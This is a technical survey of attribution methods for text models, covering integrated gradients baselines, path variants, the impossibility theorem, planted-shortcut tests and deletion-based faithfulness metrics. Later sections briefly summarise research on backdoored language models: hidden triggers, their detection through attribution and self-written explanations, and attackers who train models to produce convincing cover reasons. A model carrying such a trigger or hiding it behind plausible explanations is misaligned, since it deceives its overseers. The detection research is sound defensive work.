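For a photo and a black baseline, the point at α = 0.5 is the same photo at half the brightness. Every point on the path is a picture, and most look like photos taken in poor light. Black is still an imperfect baseline for images, because a pixel that is already black has e(i) − e′(i) = 0 and gets no credit, even if it belongs to a black cat the model has correctly recognised.

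For text, the point halfway between the zero vector and the embedding of "good" is a vector that belongs to no token. The tokenizer can't produce it and the model never received it in training, so training did nothing to make the slopes there meaningful. Suppose a second model scores "not good film" by

f = 2g − 3ng − 6n(1 − n)g

The added term is zero whenever n is 0 or 1, so the two models agree on "film", "good film", "not film" and "not good film". But integrated gradients gives "good" −0.5 and "not" −0.5 for the second model, compared with +0.5 and −1.5 for the first. Both results satisfy completeness, which fixes only the total. How the method divides that total among the tokens depends on the model's behavior on vectors that no text produces. Implementation invariance does not help either, because the two models differ on those vectors and so count as different functions.

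Real networks are smoother than an adversary's formula, so the size of this problem has to be measured. The early results on text looked plausible. In a translation of "good morning ladies and gentlemen", integrated gradients gave "and" most of the credit for the German "und". In a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the name "charles" pushed the prediction towards yes or no, which looks like an accident of the training data. However, Sundararajan and colleagues did not test whether the models relied on the highlighted words.

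### Looking for a textual black

A black image is a valid input, and people readily accept it as a picture of nothing. Text has no such input. An empty text has no positions to compare with those of the prompt, and any ordinary word has a meaning of its own. Four substitutes are common:

- The zero vector. Sundararajan and colleagues chose it because unimportant words tend to have short embeddings after training. They conceded that it is not a valid input.
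- The padding token, a filler that makes short texts as long as the others in a batch.
- The mask token, which stands for hidden words when models such as BERT learn to fill gaps.
- The average of all embeddings in the vocabulary, which generally belongs to no token either.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a target score near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly f(x). Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured the model output for texts made up only of mask or padding tokens:

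| Text made up of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

From 25 tokens on, the mask is much closer to zero. Some outputs are above 1, so they cannot be probabilities and are presumably logits. If so, a value near zero does not necessarily mean that the model is undecided, because indecision depends on the difference between the two classes' logits.

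Researchers disagree about why the mask does better than padding. Enguehard argues that the padding embedding is untrained and could be close to some word by chance, whereas training has made the mask about equally close to all words. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that padding does worse because training may have changed its embedding.

On the film-review sentences, using the mask instead of padding as the baseline raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients from 0.251 to 0.445 on DistilBERT and from 0.235 to 0.345 on BERT. Gradient times input, which has no baseline, had the same comprehensiveness in both runs, so the test had not changed. Enguehard also reports log-odds, the change in the log-probability of the predicted class when filler replaces the top words. The log-odds for gradient times input did change between runs, probably because the filler was the baseline token, so log-odds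 can't be compared across the two runs.

In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared all four baselines on tweets, film reviews and personal stories. They used a RoBERTa-based model that rates how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action. The mask was consistently the worst baseline on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, though the differences were small. The other three performed about equally, and the researchers chose the zero vector because it gave the output closest to zero at most text lengths. Enguehard had found a large gain from the mask on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, so the type of network alone does not explain the conflicting results. The tasks and the kinds of output also differ, and it is unclear which of these matters.

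A baseline can also be a realistic alternative to the prompt, such as the same medical question without the test result. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) supports this idea with a proof from work on medical applications. If the ideal baseline is a perfect counterfactual, meaning the same case without the feature in question, the largest possible error in the scores shrinks as the chosen baseline gets closer to it. The proof assumes that the model's slopes are bounded and change at a limited rate. It also assumes that an ideal counterfactual exists, but a sentence may have several reasonable ones.

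### A path through real words

If the trouble lies in the points between words, one remedy is to bend the path towards real words. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, build such a path for each word in four steps:

1. Start at the word's embedding and find its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one neighbour as an anchor. One rule takes the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment in the next step. Another takes the one that needs adjusting in the fewest dimensions.
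3. Adjust the anchor so that each of its numbers lies between those of the original word and those of the baseline. The result is the next point on the path.
4. Repeat from the anchor until the path has enough points, usually 30, and end at the baseline.

The score is then the sum, over the points, of each slope times the step to the next point. Completeness still holds in theory. Because of the adjustment in step 3, the points are near real words but not exactly on them. On BERT and the film-review sentences, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.302 to 0.249 with the first rule and to 0.173 with the second.

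Sanyal and Ren tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on three sets of film reviews, with padding as the baseline. They report that their method improved on integrated gradients and three other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. On the sentences, comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310 on DistilBERT and from 0.237 to 0.292 on BERT. The exception was RoBERTa on long reviews, where comprehensiveness fell from 0.226 to 0.198.

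Sanyal and Ren's control experiment casts doubt on the explanation that staying closer to real words improves attributions. In one version, they picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary. On DistilBERT and long reviews, log-odds (where lower is better) were −0.446 for integrated gradients, −0.834 with random anchors, and −0.878 with the best selection rule. So about 90% of the gain did not depend on choosing nearby words. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between log-odds and distance to real words ranged from −0.68 to 1.00, with an average of 0.32. Sanyal and Ren call this correlation weak and do not claim that the shorter distance caused the improvement.

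The gain also disappeared when Enguehard changed the baseline. With the mask token as the baseline instead of padding, ordinary integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness than the discretized version in all nine combinations. On DistilBERT and the sentences, the ordinary version scored 0.445 and the discretized version 0.384. In these tests, choosing a better baseline helped more than avoiding the points between word embeddings.

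### One word at a time

Enguehard had a different objection, that the straight path moves every word at once. Halfway along, every word is a mix of itself and the baseline, and the combination may mean something quite different from the original sentence. Sequential integrated gradients moves only the word it is scoring, from the mask to its real embedding, and keeps the other words fixed. It repeats this for each word, then divides all the scores by a common factor.

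With the mask as baseline, this version had higher comprehensiveness than ordinary integrated gradients in seven of the nine combinations. For BERT on the sentences, it scored 0.392, compared with 0.345 for ordinary integrated gradients. Using padding instead of the mask as the baseline made little difference.

The proof of completeness suggests a simpler explanation than preserved meaning. When only word i moves, its score before the final division must equal f(x) minus the target score with word i masked, which is the score occlusion gives when it uses a mask. If the sums are accurate, sequential integrated gradients therefore ranks words exactly as occlusion does, but it needs dozens of runs and gradient calculations per word instead of one run. It also has occlusion's weaknesses. In "not good film", with removal as the baseline, it would give "not" −3 and "good" −1 before the division,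 a total of −4, when the real difference is −1. Enguehard's comparison did not include occlusion, and a test that removes words is likely to favour a method that in effect also removes them.

The sequential version is slow. Explaining 2,000 long reviews took about five days for BERT on one graphics card. Enguehard recommends using fewer points, and ten per word still gave a comprehensiveness of 0.373, better than ordinary integrated gradients with 250 points. Aghababaei and colleagues found no such advantage on their model. With a zero baseline, the sequential version beat the ordinary one only in comprehensiveness on texts of up to about ten tokens, and it took ten times as long.

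### Evenly spaced anchors

The discretized path can move away from the straight line to the baseline, because each new anchor only has to be a neighbour of the previous one. Sinha Roy and Kundu instead mark evenly spaced points on that line first, then look for a word near each point. They adjust these anchors as Sanyal and Ren do, but use the mask token rather than the padding token as the baseline.

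For BERT on long reviews, the median completeness error fell from 110% with the older discretized path to 15%. On the film-review sentences, it fell from 44% to 26%, still far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues suggested. For DistilBERT on the same sentences, comprehensiveness was 0.389, compared with 0.301 for the older path and 0.248 for integrated gradients. The gain was much smaller for a BERT model that finds answers in a passage. With half the tokens masked, comprehensiveness for the start of the answer was 0.742, compared with 0.732 for integrated gradients.

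These comparisons mix two changes. The figures for integrated gradients on the sentences are identical to the ones Sanyal and Ren had published for the padding baseline, whereas the new method used the mask. Enguehard's results separate the effects better. The table gives comprehensiveness on the film-review sentences, with the last row from Sinha Roy and Kundu and the rest from Enguehard:

| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
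|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Uniform discretized | – | 0.389 | – | 0.293 |

With the mask as baseline, the straight-line path scored higher than both discretized paths. The last row comes from a different set of runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.445 and 0.389 is not small. The evidence for using paths through real words is therefore weak.

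All these tests used BERT and related models. GPT-style models have no mask token, so Enguehard recommends padding as their baseline, although it worked worse than the mask token with ordinary integrated gradients. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or the zero vector.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Gradients can also estimate what would happen if another token took a token's place. If u is the new token, the first-order estimate is

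f(x with u in place of i) − f(x) ≈ (e(u) − e(i)) · ∂f/∂e(i)

A single gradient calculation is enough to estimate the effect of every possible token replacement, while testing each one directly could take 50,000 or more model runs for one position. Gradient times input is the same estimate for replacing the token's embedding with the zero vector, with the sign reversed.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from the old embedding to the new one. If L is the fastest rate at which the slope can change, the error is at most

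(L / 2) · ‖e(u) − e(i)‖²

A tester can change a pixel in an image by as little as desired. Making the change ten times smaller makes the estimated effect ten times smaller but the maximum error a hundred times smaller, so the estimate becomes more accurate relative to its size. In text, the smallest possible change is to replace a token with the nearest other token, and the most interesting replacements are often much further away.

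The resulting estimate can be too large or too small. Suppose the model is undecided between two answers and a new word would raise one answer's logit by 8. The slope of the probability is 0.25 at that point, so the estimated rise is 2, from 0.5 to 2.5, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The real probability would be 0.9997. Where the curve is flat, the estimate is almost no change, as it was when gradient times input was applied to the word responsible for the 10-point lead.

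Using logits as the target score removes the impossible probabilities, but curvature inside the network still causes errors. The safe way to use such estimates is to shortlist promising replacements and then run the model on each one. Integrated gradients with the new token as baseline would correct the error, because completeness guarantees that the attributions sum to the exact change in score. However, a single run on the swapped text gives the same total with far less computation.

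### The impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients cannot answer every question about a model, even on continuous inputs, where the path causes no problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2024) proves a limit that also applies to Shapley values. In its setup, someone has to use the attribution scores to answer a question such as whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's predicted chance of defaulting on a loan.

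The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The method is complete.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score must be the one it would get from its own function alone.
- The model could be any member of a fairly rich class, which includes functions made up of several straight pieces. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

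Under these conditions, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. A rule's lowest probability of being correct over all models where the truth is "raise", plus its lowest probability over all models where the truth is "lower", is at most 1. Ignoring the scores and flipping a coin also gives a sum of 1.

An example with a single feature shows the core of the proof. One model predicts a 20% chance of default at the baseline income and 50% at the applicant's income, where its curve is rising. A second model predicts the same values at those two incomes, but its curve climbs above 50% between them and is falling when it reaches the applicant's income. Completeness gives income a score of 0.3 in both cases. Anyone who sees only this score must give the same answer for both models about whether the curve is rising or falling at the applicant's income, and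 will be wrong about one of them. With more features, linearity lets the same argument work for each feature separately.

A similar problem arises with tokens. Suppose two models give "good" a target score of 2 and the mask 0, but the first gives "fine" a score of 3 and the second gives it 1. For a one-word text, integrated gradients gives "good" an attribution of 2 in both models, but replacing it with "fine" would raise the target score in the first and lower it in the second. The attribution does correctly predict the effect of replacing "good" with the mask, because the mask is the baseline. In longer texts, even this prediction can fail. In "not good film", "good" gets an attribution of +0.5, although removing it raises the target score.

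The theorem concerns guarantees, so integrated gradients could still be useful on a typical model. A linear model is an exception to the theorem, since its slopes are the same everywhere. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also reports experiments with neural networks on tabular data and images, in which these methods often did little better than guessing, so the failure is not limited to invented functions. The paper shows that the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes, which helps with pixels but not with token swaps.

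Defenders of such methods can reply that the scores correctly measure something else. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes this argument about its own negative result, which concerns correlated features. If equally good models rank two features differently, no single ranking can be faithful to all of them. The paper does not count this against SHAP, a common way of computing Shapley values, because SHAP correctly calculates the values for each model. The same defence works against Bilodeau and colleagues, but defenders who use it give up the claim that a high score predicts what happens when someone changes the feature.

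Mindful Modeler's blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more practical defence, though it does not discuss the theorem. It objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use these methods until their goal has a perfect definition. The objection is reasonable when the scores only suggest what to examine next, but less convincing when someone relies on them alone, for example to declare that a model ignores an applicant's gender.

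Other researchers have changed the method. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores the internal parts of language models, is neither complete nor linear. It only compares scores with each other, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing and their total has no meaning. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't show that its scores are right. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that single-feature scores fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. For text, that would mean giving "not good" one score rather than dividing −1 between the two words.

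Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question first, then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. They prove that this simple approach can do better than integrated gradients and SHAP. For example, to find out whether "fine" would work better than "good", a tester can replace "good" with "fine" in the prompt and check the target score.

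## Shortcuts planted in text classifiers

Tests that remove or blank out tokens favour attribution methods that do something similar. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by planting a simple rule in the training data of text classifiers, so they knew in advance which tokens a faithful method should rank first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this protocol important because it gives controlled evidence of what a model relies on, which human highlights cannot provide.

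The planted rules imitate shortcuts, patterns that work on the training data but fail on slightly different data. For example, BERT models trained on long film reviews learned to largely ignore the rest of a review whenever it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". Developers want attribution scores to reveal shortcuts they don't already know about.

### Planting the rule

Bastings and colleagues used tokens that did not occur in the original data, shown as "zeroa" and "onea" in their published examples. They tried three rules:

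- Single token: "zeroa" means label 0 and "onea" means label 1.
- Token in context: the same tokens decide the label, but only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

They planted each rule in three datasets: sentences from film reviews, averaging 20 tokens; full film reviews, about ten times as long; and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. To make a synthetic example, they picked a random text, inserted the special tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that one token alone was not enough to predict the label.

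They trained BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on each mixed dataset. On test texts that all followed the rule, BERT's accuracy was 99.9% on average and never below 99.7%, and the LSTM did slightly better. Models trained without the rule got 50%, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

High accuracy doesn't prove that both tokens of a two-token rule matter in every text. Without the context token, a model would presumably fall back on the review's ordinary sentiment, which agrees with the planted label about half the time. Bastings and colleagues therefore also tested texts in which the rule contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

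They used two measures. If the rule involves k tokens, then

precision at k = (number of planted tokens among the k highest-ranked tokens) / k

averaged over all texts. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If the two tokens of a pair are in first and ninth place, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 9. For a single token in the film-review sentences, a random ranking had a precision of 0.06 and a mean rank of 11.

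### What each method found

The table gives precision for the main methods. IG is integrated gradients with logits as the target score, and LIME used 3,000 altered texts.

| Texts and rule | BERT: gradient norm | BERT: gradient times input | BERT: IG, zero baseline | BERT: LIME | LSTM: gradient norm | LSTM: gradient times input | LSTM: IG, zero baseline | LSTM: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
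| Sentences, single token | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentences, token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Sentences, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Long reviews, single token | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Long reviews, token in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
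| Long reviews, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Comments, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Comments, token in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Comments, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The gradient norm was nearly perfect at finding the planted tokens on BERT, although many researchers considered it too simple. On the LSTM, it scored about 0.5 on every two-token rule, typically finding one token and missing the other. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry vectors past a layer unchanged, but they did not test this.

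Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. On the LSTM, it always found the planted token when the shortcut was a single token, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut in long reviews. Its mean rank there was 212, worse than the 161 of a random ranking, so the token it missed was often near the bottom. This suggests that the token had a negative score. Testing the method only on single-token shortcuts would not have revealed this problem.

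How a method turns a token's list of slopes into one number also matters. Some researchers average the slopes instead of taking the norm. A token with slopes of 3 and −3 has a norm of 4.2 but an average of 0. On BERT, averaging gave precisions between 0.34 and 0.46.

BERT's design probably made this worse. Before its first layer, BERT subtracts from each embedding the average of its own numbers, so adding the same amount to every number changes nothing. If the researchers took gradients before this step, the true average slope was zero and the ranking reflected only rounding errors. Two details fit this explanation:

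- The slopes of the probability are the slopes of the logit times one factor per text, so both targets should rank the tokens of a text identically. They gave the same precision for the norm, but for averaged slopes it was 0.41 with logits and 0.43 with probabilities on single tokens in sentences.
- In the logit version of that test, the planted token came first in 41% of the sentences, but its mean rank was 12. In the other sentences, its average rank must have been about 20, close to last. A score that is large but has an arbitrary sign would produce this pattern.

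Bastings and colleagues blame averaging for the results of Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who found single planted tokens in film-review sentences only 12–13% of the time. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because such tokens were found with averaging about 41% of the time in Bastings and colleagues' own test.

The choice of baseline strongly affected integrated gradients on BERT. With logits as the target score and 100 points on the path, the average precision over the nine tests was 0.65 with the mask token, 0.44 with the zero vector and 0.36 with padding. With probabilities as the target score, the average with the mask token fell to 0.43. The LSTM had no mask token, and no baseline was best on all its tests.

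On BERT, LIME's average precision rose from 0.68 with 100 altered texts to 0.82 with 1,000, but only to 0.83 with 3,000. These tests replaced removed words with UNK, the token for unknown words. Using the mask token instead lowered precision for the token-in-context shortcut in sentences from 0.88 to 0.62. Bastings and colleagues suggest that UNK worked better because it appeared in BERT's training on the classification task, whereas the mask token appeared only in its earlier, general training.

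*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that diffusion language models learn to treat the mask as a sign for "no information here", because they are trained to fill in masked tokens at every position. Ordinary next-token models have no such sign, and a zero vector or padding is out-of-distribution for them. Training a diffusion model includes the mask and the real token but not the mixtures between them, which casts doubt on the paper's further claim that the path from mask to token runs through states the model was trained on.

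### Why integrated gradients matched gradient times input

For BERT, integrated gradients from a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine tests, whether it used 100 steps or 1,000, and the mean ranks differed by at most 1. Bastings and colleagues conclude that a single step and 1,000 steps give the same result. They do not say why, but normalisation might explain it.

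BERT normalises each embedding v before its first layer:

LN(v) = (v − mean(v)) / √(Var(v) + ε)

The mean and variance are taken over the numbers in v, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learned scale and shift that follow don't affect the argument. Halving v halves both the numerator and the denominator, so the result barely changes. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline multiplies the embeddings by a number α that rises from 0 to 1. So unless α is extremely small, the rest of BERT receives almost the same input at every point, and the target score hardly changes.

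This explains why the scores would be close to zero, but not why the two methods would rank tokens in the same order. For that, consider how fast the normalised vector changes along the path. It equals v − mean(v) times α/√(α² Var(v) + ε), and the rate of change of this factor is

ε / (α² Var(v) + ε)^(3/2) ≈ ε / (α³ Var(v)^(3/2))

So at each point on the path, a token's contribution is approximately its gradient-times-input score divided by α³. Since α is the same for every token, averaging over the path multiplies all the scores by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

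Three other results are consistent with this explanation. The two methods differed on the LSTM, which did not normalise its embeddings, for example 0.67 against 0.35 on long reviews with a token in context. They also differed on BERT with the mask token as baseline, where the path changes the direction of the embedding as well as its length. The choice between logits and probabilities affected integrated gradients with a mask or padding baseline but not with the zero baseline, as expected if the target score stayed the same along the path from zero.

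Researchers have proved related results for a single normalisation step. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed in *XAI for Transformers* that the step preserves only a fraction ε/(Var + ε) of the total gradient-times-input score, and called this "relevance collapse". They fix it by treating the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) proved in *LibraGrad* that the scores vanish as ε approaches zero. In their tests on image models, correcting normalisation and other operations raised gradient times input only from 37.0 to 38.1 on a deletion test where a random ranking scored 26.9, so normalisation is unlikely to be the method's only problem.

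The explanation for BERT depends on which embeddings the researchers scaled, but they do not specify this. BERT adds a position vector and a segment vector to each word's vector before normalising. If the researchers scaled only the word's vector, the direction of the sum changed along the path and the explanation fails.

Logits and probabilities gave the same precision for gradient-times-input, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation even if the whole sum was scaled. The standard BERT code sets ε to 10⁻¹², which would make the gradient-times-input scores smaller than the rounding errors of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Logits and probabilities should then have given slightly different results, as they did for averaged slopes. Either the setup was nonstandard or the explanation is incomplete.

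Comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′), as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, would help to test this explanation. If the explanation is right, almost all of the change in the target score happens very close to zero, where the evenly spaced points miss it, so the scores would add up to far less than f(x) − f(x′). Their case for the zero vector was that unimportant words have short embeddings, but normalisation also weakens this case by removing differences in length.

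The argument does not carry over directly to models such as Llama, in which the original embedding also bypasses the first normalisation.

### How far the results reach

Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for checking whether a simple combination of tokens decides a BERT classifier's label. Their results support little beyond that, because each figure comes from a single training run and both models are small by current standards.

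The planted tokens are also unlike ordinary words. A made-up token that decides the label regardless of the rest of the text is probably easy for the gradient norm to detect, because small changes to its embedding affect the prediction far more than changes to any other token's embedding. In ordinary text, the evidence for a label is usually spread over many words. This may be why plain gradients sometimes did worse than a random ranking in Jantsch and colleagues' tests on ordinary text, though the model and the kind of test also differed.

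The rules are also purely lexical, meaning that particular tokens decide the label. Bastings and colleagues chose such rules because attribution scores belong to tokens, and they doubt that anyone could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), integrated gradients concentrated on a planted trigger word, but no single word stood out when the trigger was the length of the text.

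### Planted rules in generative models

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) placed the decisive evidence in the prompt instead of the training data. Each prompt contains a question and at least ten worked examples, all but one of which fit two rules. For instance, "aa → aaaa" could mean "add two letters" or "double the number of letters". The example "vvv → vvvvv" fits only the first rule, so the correct continuation of "i →" is "iii". A faithful method should give the "vvv → vvvvv" example a high score.

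The experiment covered six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, each fine-tuned on the tasks. Each example's score was the sum of its tokens' scores, and the test was whether the decisive example ranked in the top two. With ten examples, a random ranking would put it there 20% of the time.

The gradient norm often did better than gradient times input and integrated gradients, as it had on BERT. Integrated gradients had the lowest accuracy of the three on all six tasks. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because a prompt partway along the integration path may no longer describe the same task. The zero vector was a better baseline than padding on all six tasks, but they compared the two only on Gemma-2-2B. No method was reliable, and three of the tasks were hard for all of them. The gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models, so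 a method's success on a small model is weak evidence that it will work on a large one.

Erasing one example at a time worked best overall, as expected, since the researchers designed the tasks to be unsolvable without the decisive example. But on Gemma-2-2B it ranked that example in the top two only 52–59% of the time on four of the five rule-learning tasks. When Ye and colleagues removed the example, the model often followed a default rule. In one task, the answer is either the letter in a fixed position or the letter that differs from the rest. Without the decisive example, the model was right 98% of the time when the position rule was correct and 0.5% when the other rule was.

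When the default was correct, the model did not need the decisive example, so a low score for that example was arguably faithful. Each rule was correct in half the questions. A method that always found the example when the model needed it, and picked at random otherwise, would score 60%, close to the observed figures. Bastings and colleagues had guarded against this problem by confirming that models trained without the rule were right only half the time.

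The evidence can also come from natural text. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses real sentences in which the subject determines the form of the verb, and evaluates methods by whether they highlight the subject. A grammar program, which makes some mistakes, labelled the subjects. The quality of the explanations differed between model families, and the researchers leave the reasons to future work. As with Yin and Neubig's grammar tests, the model may have relied on words other than the subject.

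*LLM Forensics* (2026) applies a version of gradient times input to internal features, rather than input tokens, in models with a hidden trigger planted for French output. In late layers, some features got high scores because they helped to produce French text, even though changing them did not control the planted behavior. The researchers therefore treat attribution only as supporting evidence and also test features by removing or strengthening them.

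Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, planted triggers in classifiers built on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and examined the short reasons the models wrote for their labels. They measured how much of each reason's wording came from the input and flagged texts where the overlap was unusually low. On all five datasets, this method detected triggered texts better than every other detector they compared. It worked less well against attackers who had also trained the model to write convincing reasons, and a more thorough check recovered only part of the lost performance.

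## Deleting tokens and comparing with random choices

Testers who plant a rule in the training data know which tokens an attribution method should highlight, but only for models trained on the planted examples. For an ordinary model and an ordinary text, testers usually delete the highlighted tokens and measure how far the target score falls. That fall means little unless they also measure the fall from deleting the same number of random tokens.

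### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard formulas come from a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the correct answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures. If p(x) is the probability of the predicted class on the full text x, and r is the set of highlighted tokens, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

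sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on a full review, 0.35 without the highlighted words and 0.80 on those words alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability from deleting the highlighted words, which is 0.55. Sufficiency is the drop from keeping only those words, which is 0.10. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

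Many later papers turn sufficiency round so that higher is better, and rescale it with the model's output on a blank input, p(∅). Apart from a cap at 1, the version in Zhao and Aletras (2023), *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, comes to

normalised sufficiency = [p(r alone) − p(∅)] / [p(x) − p(∅)]

A value of 1 means the highlighted tokens do as well as the full text, and 0 means they do no better than a blank.

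Both measures depend on how many tokens the tester deletes, so DeYoung and colleagues also deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results. A deletion curve plots the fall in probability against the share of tokens deleted, and the average summarises the curve in one number.

They also ranked tokens at random ten times for reference. On film reviews, deleting LIME's top tokens lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention's top tokens and 0.058 for random ones. The random rankings also show when a method does worse than random. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Keeping only attention's top tokens lowered the probability by 0.583 there, compared with 0.487 for random tokens. By comprehensiveness,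 which measures the drop when the top tokens are deleted, attention was slightly better than random, at 0.105 against 0.081.

### What broken text does to the output

The best-known objection to deletion is that a broken sentence can change the output whichever words are missing. Hase and colleagues tested whether the way of removing words makes a difference. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They did this in five ways, always removing the same tokens:

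- cutting them out
- replacing them with the mask token
- setting their embeddings to zero
- blocking attention to their positions
- averaging the model's predictions over plausible replacement words

The method of removing words can affect accuracy even when the same words are removed. On film-review sentences, BERT was up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate with zeroed embeddings than with the mask token. Averaging over replacement words was often more than 10 points worse than the best option. This result is harder to interpret because a plausible replacement can also add false information, such as "great" where the review had "terrible". For models without special training, Hase and colleagues recommend the mask token or blocked attention.

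Strange inputs also make deletion scores easy to game. Hase and colleagues drew random sets of tokens, using about 1,000 model runs per text, and kept the best-scoring set. On sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI, the model's confidence fell by 20 points when it was given only LIME's top tokens, but did not fall when it was given only the best random set. The model had not necessarily relied on those tokens in the full text, because among hundreds of fragments, some will push its confidence close to 100% by accident.

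One response is to fill the gaps with fluent text from a trained editor. A simpler one is to keep deleting tokens but compare every result with those of random deletions from the same text.

### Fifty random choices per text

In *ICE*, published in March 2026, Basu and Chakraborty based their whole test on this comparison. They used seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets: film-review sentences, long film reviews, e-SNLI and news articles sorted by topic. They ranked the tokens in 500 texts per dataset by attention, averaged over all layers and heads, or by gradients. They tested sufficiency by keeping the top 20% of tokens and removing the rest.

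Their measure is the normalised sufficiency defined above. In their worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a probability of 0.78 of being positive. It gives "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone 0.72, and an empty text 0.50:

(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

The two words preserve 79% of the signal. The tester then repeats the calculation with 50 random pairs of words. If the highlighted pair beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

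Ties count as losses, which matters for very short texts. Five words contain only ten pairs, so a random pair matches the highlighted pair one time in ten, and a useless method would win about 45% of the time instead of 50%. With 20 tokens, of which four are kept, there are 4,845 possible sets and the effect is negligible.

Basu and Chakraborty ran everything twice. In the deletion version, they cut out the tokens that were not highlighted. In the infill version, they replaced them with stretches of text from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away a label. The highlighted words then have to hold their own against words like "slow" and "familiar". These are the win rates for attention, in per cent:

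| Model | e-SNLI, deletion | e-SNLI, infill | Long reviews, deletion | Long reviews, infill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 44.0 | 38.3 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 66.6 | 65.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86.4 | 42.6 | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2 | 74.0 | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.3 | 77.5 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.1 | 67.5 | 83.8 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 63.7 | 65.5 | 84.6 | 80.5 |

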